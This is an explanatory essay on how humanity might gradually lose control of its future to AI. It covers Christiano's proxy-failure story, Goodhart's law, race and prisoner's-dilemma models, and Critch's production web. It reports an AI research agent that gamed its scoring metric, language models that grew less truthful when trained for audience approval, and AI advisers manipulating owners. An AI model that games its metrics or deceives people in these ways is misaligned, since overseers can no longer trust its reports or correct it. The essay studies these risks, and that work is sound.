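# How humanity could gradually lose control of its future through market, regulatory and coordination failures

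## What does it mean for humanity to lose control gradually?

Gradual loss of control is a possible outcome of artificial intelligence (AI) development in which people's ability to steer their collective future declines step by step, without anyone seizing power. Discussion of catastrophic AI risk has mostly focused on people misusing AI, for instance to make new bioweapons, and on AI systems abruptly escaping human control. Gradual loss of control requires neither. Companies, government agencies and individuals hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better at them, and each choice looks sensible to whoever makes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the process its name and argued that it could end in a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

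In a hypothetical country partway through losing human control, everyone is well fed, crime is low, petty corruption has nearly gone, and public services work better than anyone remembers. Elections take place on schedule, but the ministers who win them ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law requires, because no human official can follow it all any longer. An oversight board uses more AI systems to check the administration's decisions. The treasury depends on the profits of automated firms, so a general strike would barely reduce its income, and police software detects a protest before the marchers have met. A new government takes office after promising to end a programme that most voters dislike. It orders the change, but little happens, and when the minister asks who is responsible, nobody can name a person.

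Most of these details come from a sketch by Kulveit and colleagues of a state that has automated its administration, courts and police. The minister's useless order is based on Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), in which military leaders give an order, see it ignored, and realize that they now have authority in name only.

### What counts as control

People can lose control of their future without losing a war or going hungry, so saying what they have lost requires a definition of control. Definitions differ in how much influence they require. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) calls humanity permanently disempowered once it can no longer meaningfully exert "any influence" over the state and direction of civilisation. By that standard, humanity would still count as empowered if it had a small but real say. *How Could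 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) requires "meaningful agency", which is people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. Under this definition, people need not supervise every action or understand every component, and they can delegate a task without losing control as long as they can take it back.

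People may not have even that much control today. David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's post, thought that talk of disempowerment presupposes a control that nobody has properly defined. Suppose most citizens of a liberal democracy want a company to switch off a certain data centre and stop running a certain AI model. They cannot reliably make this happen, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way. Even a supermajority could not simply dictate it, and certainly not quickly. Critics could fairly add, he wrote, that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, and that AI has had little to do with either.

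David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagreed with the last part. He thought it had been wrong for the past couple of years, and for longer if one counts earlier technologies, such as algorithmic trading and marketing, that model people and help turn money into influence. He sees gradual disempowerment as a continuation of old trends. He said his co-author David Duvenaud would rather stress that things change once people become redundant. Manheim granted a trend of a couple of decades at most, and he and Krueger ended roughly in agreement.

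The data-centre example is good, but it proves less than it seems to. Law provides much of the data centre's protection, and voters can slowly change it by electing people who amend it and relying on officials and police to enforce the amendment. In the imagined country, voters have lost that slower route too. And the resistance a majority meets today comes from other people, such as owners, judges and the minority. The example therefore shows how unevenly people share control, but not how much they hold in total. The new element in the argument about AI is a decline in that total.

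Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three kinds of loss, which differ in what is lost and who loses it. The philosophical paper is about sudden takeover, but its distinctions also apply to gradual loss of control. Domination means being subject to illegitimate power. Incapacitation means that a person can no longer build a flourishing life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something worthwhile. Disenfranchisement means that humanity, as a species, loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A comfortable, idle population might escape incapacitation and still be wholly disenfranchised. Bales accepts an odd consequence of this definition of disenfranchisement. If a single human despot ruled the world by whim, humanity as a species would still be in charge. Power concentration, in which a few people gain control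 while most lose it, is therefore a different outcome from all people losing control together.

Individuals can lose control long before humanity does collectively. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's actual use of chatbots, suggests a link between the two. Before people compete with autonomous AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who work with AI assistants. If those teams produce work that departs from the values people would express unaided, and still win because they are faster or more capable, then economically and culturally important work will drift away from human values while humans are still doing part of it. This link is a conjecture about competition, and evidence about single conversations cannot establish it.

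A state that automates its army, planning and administration may gain power over its neighbours while its own voters lose control of it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries hold back from such automation, the most powerful economies will belong to the states whose people have the least say.

They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but their share of influence shrinks. The country described above is an example. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Vladimir Nesov, in the same discussion as Manheim, doubted that a shrinking share of influence must mean a loss of control. He argued that personal autonomy means running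 one's own affairs, not the world, and that state sovereignty is similar. Humans might govern a well-supplied civilisation of their own inside a larger one made up mostly of AI systems. Whether that would be tolerable or would amount to life on a reservation depends on who guarantees the supplies, and on whether the smaller civilisation could do anything if the guarantee lapsed.

### Where the idea comes from

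The worry is older than today's AI. Kulveit and colleagues find a forerunner in Nick Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy of existential risks, which included a future in which evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's core values. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, recast the idea for machine learning. *What failure looks like* describes an AI catastrophe in two parts. In the first, society gets ever better at pursuing proxies, which are measurable quantities, such as reported crime, that stand in for things that matter but are hard to measure, such as actual safety. In the second, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy until some shock sets off a general breakdown. Christiano thought the stock image of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong, but he didn't claim that either part of his own account was new. He presented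 both as what happens if people fail to build aligned AI, meaning systems that do what their users or developers intend.

A year later, in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke argued that the first part needed more detail on whether the world Christiano described would get stuck in that condition, and how bad it would be if it did. Getting stuck is called lock-in, meaning that people who want to reverse a state of affairs no longer can. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could produce it. The first is a collective action problem, in which each actor gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off. He supported the mechanisms with historical precedents, which he called "far from decisive evidence". As for how bad lock-in would be, he thought Christiano had in mind a world in some ways better than the present one, where human values survive as one force among many.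 That world would pass GideonF's test but fail the Sienickis', so whether Christiano's first story is about disempowerment depends on the definition used.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project placed such stories in a larger model of how the main hypotheses in debates about catastrophic AI risk depend on one another. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* (2021), the seventh part of the project's series, covers the failures that the model's other branches lead to. Related ideas appeared in the following years. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described automated companies that trade mainly with each other until they have no business reason to protect human well-being. Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote about AI harms that accumulate unnoticed until some event causes a weakened society to collapse.

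*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, followed in January 2025. An eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, which argues for a thesis and need not report an experiment. Clarke had suspected in a footnote that Christiano's first scenario might come about even if alignment were solved, but had left the matter for another time. Kulveit and colleagues took it up, and they trace the loss of control to institutions no longer needing people, whereas Christiano traces it to what AI systems optimise.

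### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims. The first is that human actions influence large systems, such as governments and economies, which in turn shape humanity's collective future. These systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, but nothing inherent in them keeps them that way. "Aligned" has a broader meaning here than in "aligned AI" and describes how far any system, whether an economy or a chatbot, satisfies human wants. Kulveit and colleagues leave aside whether the system is also just.

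The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People keep these systems aligned through explicit and implicit control. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting firms. Implicit control arises, whether or not anyone intends it, because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. For example, a customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee although no authority has decreed it. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because the customer has money, which comes mainly from the customer's own work. So far, the economy has consisted largely of people producing things for people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product, and the share paid for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

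States likewise need their people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. The need for an educated workforce and a willing army has pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator must staff the security services with people who might refuse an order. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

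According to the third claim, both kinds of control weaken as these systems come to rely less on human labour and cognition. Implicit control weakens directly, and explicit control weakens with it because much of its force depends on people being needed. A strike has little force if nobody needs to employ the strikers, and an election result has no effect unless someone carries it out. Bales raises a difficulty for any argument of this kind, which is that the power to get things done is not a fixed stock, so AI systems could gain some without people losing any. When a researcher cures a cancer, for example, the researcher gains wealth and the patients gain health, and nobody need lose anything. The third claim gives a reason why people would still lose power as AI systems gain it, since leverage, unlike health, depends on being hard to replace.

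The best evidence that states answer to people because they depend on them comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. But their rulers still have to keep elites and the military loyal, so they still depend on people, though less. Nobody has ever observed an economy or a state that needs no people. Kulveit and colleagues say this is why implicit control is so easy to overlook. It is equally a reason for caution, because the claim goes well beyond any recorded case.

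Fourth, where existing systems reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people did. Fifth, the systems depend on one another, so problems in one can spread to others. For example, a firm can use its money to win favourable regulation, then use that regulation to make more money. Sixth, it follows that if several systems drift away from human preferences together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes and, in the extreme case, unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

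This last claim is the least secure. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanence needs its own evidence, because a long period of dependence does not show that nobody could ever end it. Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that in gradual scenarios feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas the history of technology is full of conflict and reversals. He has a point, because although Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and list remedies, they say much more about what would weaken resistance than about what would make it succeed. Their six claims describe a pressure towards losing control, and its effect depends on how well people can resist it.

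Institutions that no longer need people could still serve them, as long as people kept some effective means of correcting those institutions. Four kinds of failure would take those means away. Measurement fails when indicators keep rising while the things they used to track decline. Coordination fails when firms or states would all prefer to keep people in charge, but each would lose too much by doing so alone. Markets fail when income goes to the owners of machines, and people without such income lose their influence over what the economy produces. Regulation fails when governments, which should correct the other three failures, fall behind the industry they oversee or come to serve its interests.

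## How does optimising what can be measured lead society away from what people want?

A police department can count only the crimes that people report. If it promotes officers for lowering that count, they can do well by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. Most large institutions rely partly on such proxies, and people have long gamed them. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that machine learning will make the gaming so effective that easily measured goals will replace people's intentions in determining where society goes.

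### Christiano's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out different messages and keep whichever works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't do this, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. That task requires understanding why a piece of advice should lead somewhere good.

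2. Machine learning widens this advantage. It can try a huge number of strategies, so it improves persuasion far more than it improves the kind of help that Bob needs. People now steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects this to count for less and less beside forms of reasoning that trial and error has sharpened.

3. Institutions try to use the new power by giving AI systems proxies to pursue. A company's profit stands in for its value to consumers. Complaints, reported crimes and people's reported sense of security stand in for safety. Whether a law seems to address a problem stands in for whether it does.

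4. The proxies come apart from the goals. Companies may begin by making things people want, but eventually they raise profits mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police systems suppress complaints and hide their own failures. Legislation comes to work by weakening people's ability to see problems and by supplying convincing stories about where the world is going.

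5. Repairs come to rely on proxies too. For a while, people notice the abuses, choose better measures and ban the worst tactics. As the system grows more complex, this work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so it too comes to depend on trial and error aimed at some measurable result. An AI system that audits crime statistics, for example, might learn to produce audits that look thorough.

The first three steps extend things that already happen, but the last two are predictions, and Christiano doesn't say how fast he expects them to come true. He thinks people really will get richer for a while, which is one reason he doubts there will be a moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong. In his account, even the investors who appear to be winning lose out. They own shares in ever more profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but they end up surrounded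 by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

Profit and crime statistics have long been useful. Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for why they would stop being useful once AI systems pursue them.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal it stands for once people or machines optimise the measure. In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

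Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal, so picking the cases with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who chooses basketball players by height alone. The coach would get a tall team but probably not the best one. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is fairly harmless by itself, because a tall team is still likely to beat a random one.

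In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the world into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict damage as they used to. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by simply changing them, without anyone learning more.

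Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Campbell's law describes the same danger for public statistics. The more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Christiano's companies and police systems mostly fail in this way or by tampering with the measure directly. Manheim and Garrabrant think AI makes the whole family of problems more important, because their size depends on how much optimising power someone directs at the proxy.

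Optimising a measure does not always do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the difference depends on how often the measure and the goal diverge by a very large amount. If such gaps are rare enough, extra effort is merely wasted, but if they are common, searching for the highest score tends to find cases where the score is badly wrong.

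### When leaving something out does harm

Christiano's argument needs the strong form, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives one set of conditions that produces it. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a machine's objective. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually reduces another. The machine increases the attributes in its objective as far as it can. If it reaches a final state, every attribute the person left out is at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further to increase the ones in its objective.

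That may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Loosely, the first is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute left out of the proxy can fall so low that no gain elsewhere makes up for it.

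The decline can follow a period of real success. Suppose a town has 100 hours of police time a week. It spends *a* hours answering calls, which it counts, and the remaining *b* hours getting to know neighbourhoods, which it doesn't. Let the town's welfare be √*a* + √*b*, so that both activities are useful but each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The town starts with *a* at 20 and welfare at 13.4. As *a* rises to 50, welfare rises to 14.1, so anyone who compares the two will find the count a good guide. If *a* keeps rising, welfare falls back to 13.4 when *a* is 80 and to 10 when it is 100. Moving the last hour from neighbourhoods to calls lowers welfare by about 0.95, which is more than the town gained from moving the first thirty.

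The count rises throughout, and its early success is weak evidence of the final outcome. The example is milder than the theorem because welfare can't fall below 10, however far the town pushes the count. Welfare could fall without limit only if the town neglected something whose shortage could do unlimited harm.

Choosing better measures doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total of all four eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two the designers tell the system to raise.

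Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about objectives that reward an AI system for outcomes, regardless of how it achieves them. They grant that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign and that developers can typically fix the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective of this kind produces catastrophe, because a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information about what its designer wants. An incompetent system is safe under these conditions. For example, an AI system that maintains an electricity grid's software could do little harm by acting at random, because it would need considerable skill even to get a change accepted. Limiting a system's abilities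 by the right amount produces good results, as stopping at 50 hours would in the town.

Both proofs assume that nobody changes the objective and that the optimiser keeps optimising. Governments and companies often change what they measure, and they usually stop well short of the extreme. The proofs therefore show where an uncorrected process leads, but not how far any real institution has gone. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the strategies an optimiser finds. Their demand for separate evidence of permanence also applies to proxy failures.

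### Evidence from policing, feeds and language models

As a precedent for Christiano's story, Clarke cites CompStat, a system American police departments have used to track crime and police activity. Its figures influence officers' pay and promotion. Officers under-reported and misreported crimes to keep the crime figures down, and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to keep the activity figures up. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers interviewed put the real fall at about 40%. Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they should be treated with some caution. If they are right, the reported figures doubled the apparent improvement, but the real improvement was still large. Clarke thinks CompStat may still have left cities less safe than they would have been without it, because police introduced other successful measures at the same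 time that could account for the fall in crime. He also gives a milder case, the pressure on academics to publish, which distorts research but may do more good than harm.

Social media companies rank posts by how likely users are to click, reply or linger, and they can measure the results within hours. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gives users what they say they want. In February 2023, for each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

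The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents. When the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see such tweets, the ranked ones scored only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and the ranked political tweets scored lower than the recent ones, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political content, then, the ranking improved the proxy while showing users tweets they said they wanted less.

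The study covered users at a single point in time, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Lasting harm is harder to establish. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how much people disliked the other political side, measured up to three months later. Those experiments could not detect slower changes, such as writers learning to produce whatever the ranking promotes.

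The feed study compared existing rankings, so it could not show what happens to an AI system as someone trains it harder on a proxy. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played an audience of twenty people, who compared two messages at a time and explained their choices. El and Zou trained the models on the messages most of the audience preferred and, in a second version, also on the audience's explanations. A separate model then checked the messages for deception and other harmful content.

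The table shows the results of the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns show the percentage of messages the checker flagged.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
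| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, training for approval made the model less truthful, even though it was instructed to stick to the facts. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people partly shared the simulated audience's taste, preferring the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

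However, the rates of harm are low, and the abstract makes the trade-off look starker than it is by reporting relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation for a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, it also pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. In the first version of the training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but won almost no additional customers. The experiments support the claim that optimising for approval can reduce honesty as a side effect, but they don't show that dishonesty always increases approval or that more training would keep reducing honesty.

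*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that had to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups, and was scored on how coherent the groups were. The agent found that it could raise its score by making the system's codebook, its stock of codes for groups, as large as possible. The groups became ever finer, until those at the deeper levels contained a single item each and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers limited the number of levels and added another metric, but in 15 runs with more than 150 rounds of changes, the agent never met all three of their criteria for a usable result at once. They concluded that the criteria conflicted, so the later failures don't all count as gaming.

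Whether such failures get worse as systems improve matters a great deal to Christiano's argument. Alexander Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents often got higher proxy scores and lower true scores than less capable ones. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes this result when comparing AI agents with human ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when language models optimise a learned stand-in for human judgement. Its researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the stand-in deliberately, and warned that the trends they found might not hold once models could. The agent in the 2026 study raised its score through an ordinary design choice, without any such manipulation.

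### Can people keep repairing the proxies?

People often notice that a proxy has failed and replace it. YouTube's recommendation system began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. Banning social media would be extremely hard, but improving the recommendations didn't require a ban. Likewise, a society might come to depend on AI systems without depending on any particular objective they pursue. If people can keep changing the objectives, a bad proxy does some harm for a few years before they replace it.

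Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide theoretical support for this reply. In their model, the machine can improve the person's welfare at each step if the person updates the proxy at regular intervals, each time telling the machine to raise whatever matters most at that point. In the town example, this would mean switching to neighbourhood work once *a* reached 50. But the guarantee holds only if the person sees the actual state of the world and knows what matters most in it. The machine must also not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the updates.

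Christiano accepts that repairs will work for a while, so the dispute is about whether these conditions will last. Clarke thinks the CompStat gaming came to light because human institutions are fairly easy to understand from the inside, and he worried that machine-learning systems would be harder to understand. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that such systems are far easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual people with them need not make an institution more opaque. Clarke agreed, but thought that competition might favour new kinds of institution that nobody understands as well.

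Repairs can also cause problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked their collected tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so they could not tell whether a real platform would do better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends using several metrics together and adding qualitative accounts, such as the experiences of the people affected. Using several metrics may not be enough by itself, since the sorting agent still failed to meet all three criteria together even with an added metric.

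Repairs seem to work when someone can check whether the goal has been met without relying on the proxy. A hierarchy whose deeper groups hold one item each is plainly useless whatever its score, and police officers can tell an interviewer what they did. Checking whether a law has solved a problem is much harder if the evidence comes from the same systems that drafted the law and monitor its effects. Christiano's fifth step is plausible in such cases, but none of the evidence above shows people completely losing the ability to repair a proxy.

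Current language models usually work out what a loosely worded request means and do roughly that, whereas in 2019 researchers commonly pictured a system that took a badly written objective literally. This weakens the second step of Christiano's argument. Bob can now ask a chatbot to compare Alice's record with his own values and get a useful answer, which is the kind of help that was expected to lag behind what trial and error could achieve. The difference between objectives in Marklund and colleagues may partly explain this. Language models first learn by imitating human writing, an objective based on what a system does rather than the outcomes it achieves. Training on outcomes comes later, and the danger described in their proof applies to that training.

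An AI system that follows instructions well offers less protection when the institution itself is pursuing a proxy. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* were clearly told to be truthful, and most still became less truthful because their training rewarded whatever the audience preferred. A police chief who asks for fewer reported crimes may get fewer reports without any drop in crime, even from an AI system that interprets the request correctly. To prevent this, the institution would have to pursue something better than its proxy and accept the losses that follow. A company that went back to the Llama model from before this training would make slightly fewer false claims about its products, but would lose the customers who preferred the new pitches.

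## Why would competitors hand over decisions they would rather keep?

If all companies gave up their less truthful sales models at once, none would lose customers to the others, but no company can count on its rivals to do so. Companies deciding how much to leave to AI face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that let AI systems choose investments and manage supply chains, perhaps until the careful firms can't compete at all. A manager can see where this leads and still hand decisions to AI, because refusing alone would mostly send business to competitors.

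### A game with two firms

Suppose two lenders use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, and each must choose whether to keep human review of the decisions. Review is slow and expensive, but both lenders would rather keep it because it lets managers understand and correct what their company does. The payoffs below combine profit with the value each lender puts on staying in control.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
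|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A drops review** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 4 by dropping it and only 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it too and only 1 by keeping it. Dropping review is therefore better for A whatever B does, a dominant strategy in game theory, and the same is true for B. Both firms drop review and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it, and neither has to be reckless or misinformed for this to happen. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook example of a collective action problem.

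Real competitors usually face the same choice repeatedly, and that can change the result. Suppose each firm keeps review until it sees the other drop it, then drops review for good. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. A firm that always keeps review gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that drops it gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping review is at least as good if δ is at least 1/2.

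Now suppose it takes three rounds to detect a breach. The cheating firm collects 4 three times before the punishment starts, so a firm does at least as well by keeping review only if 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ³, which means δ must be at least 0.79. If detection takes twelve rounds, δ must be at least 0.94. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep review if breaches were detected at once but drop it if detection took three rounds, even though they want the same things in both cases. Monitoring therefore matters as much as good will, and human review is hard to monitor because a lender can keep its reviewers on the payroll while they approve whatever the system proposes.

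The discount factor δ falls if the firms think their rivalry may soon end. If there is a 40% chance each round that one firm pulls so far ahead that the other stops mattering, δ can't exceed 0.6, which is enough to sustain cooperation if detection is instant but not if it is delayed by three rounds. Even patient firms with perfect monitoring may fail to cooperate, because if each expects the other to drop review from the start, neither gains by keeping it.

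This argument assumes that the firms are better off with review, which can be hard to establish. Clarke gives the example of American police departments that use predictive algorithms biased against people of colour. A police chief who recognises the problem still has crime targets and a limited budget, so giving up the algorithm would probably raise reported crime and damage the chief's career. Rohin Shah replied that it wasn't clear people would, on reflection, prefer more crime, higher costs and merely human bias, and Clarke agreed. If both lenders got 3.5 from dropping review together, there would be no dilemma, and automation would have made them better off.

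The payoffs can also change as automation proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers who expect a task to be automated have less reason to invest in the human skills it requires. Reviewers then become scarcer and worse at their jobs, and a firm that keeps review no longer gets a payoff of 3.

### A race with a winner

The loser of one round in the lending game can try again in the next, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race that ends when one team builds the first transformative AI system. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.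 If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, its system is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if that number is 1 or more. Adding teams makes each of them less careful, because a team that would probably have lost anyway risks little by lowering its safety.

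Armstrong and colleagues also modelled races in which each team knows only its own capability and races in which it knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* = 1, which means a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. A higher μ means capability matters more in the race and skimping on safety matters less.

| What the teams know | μ = 3, two teams | μ = 3, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
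|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% | 10% | 22% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous here. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety just enough that the second team won't try to overtake it, so the risk is higher when the two are close. More teams usually mean more risk too, except in the middle row at μ = 10. This is because teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. In the top row, halving it cuts the risk for five teams at μ = 3 from 40% to zero.

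This is consistent with the lending game, even though firms there needed to know more about each other. They needed to know whether their rivals were complying, whereas the teams here learn how capable their rivals are. An inspector's report that a rival is keeping its safety promises makes cooperation easier, but a report that the rival is almost as capable may lead teams to rush. In practice it is hard to provide one kind of information without the other, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capability can itself make trust harder. Their model also places all the danger at the moment one team wins, so it fits the companies developing AI better than the banks and ministries that gradually come to depend on it.

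### Moloch and the production web

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes the same trap in farming, arms races, education and much else. Alexander thinks competition without coordination keeps people living in a way that none of them want. When rivals compete for one thing, somebody can usually get more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who make the sacrifice win, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end everyone is roughly where they started, but without what they gave up. A clothing manufacturer might like to pay better wages, for example, but can't if competitors with lower prices would then put it out of business.

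Alexander lists four things that have kept the process from running its full course: spare resources, physical limits (exhausted workers produce less), coordination through laws and customs, and the need to please customers, workers and voters. He expects technology to weaken all of these except coordination. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply than a person can, the plantation no longer needs to offer conditions that people will accept.

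Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that niceness can win if we assume little more than that people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the lending game it would take more. If each firm counted a twentieth of its rival's payoff as its own, dropping review would still be dominant in a single round, and would remain so until the share reached a half. In the repeated game, counting a twentieth lowers the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.46, or from 0.79 to 0.77 if detection takes three rounds, which helps much less than faster detection would.

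*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes where such competition might lead. In Critch's story, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it close deals faster, so the others fall behind. Heavily automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin trading mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They replace their remaining workers, on generous terms, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

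Nobody in the story can stop this. Regulators can't follow the transactions. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts see low prices and find no harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The web goes on to use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

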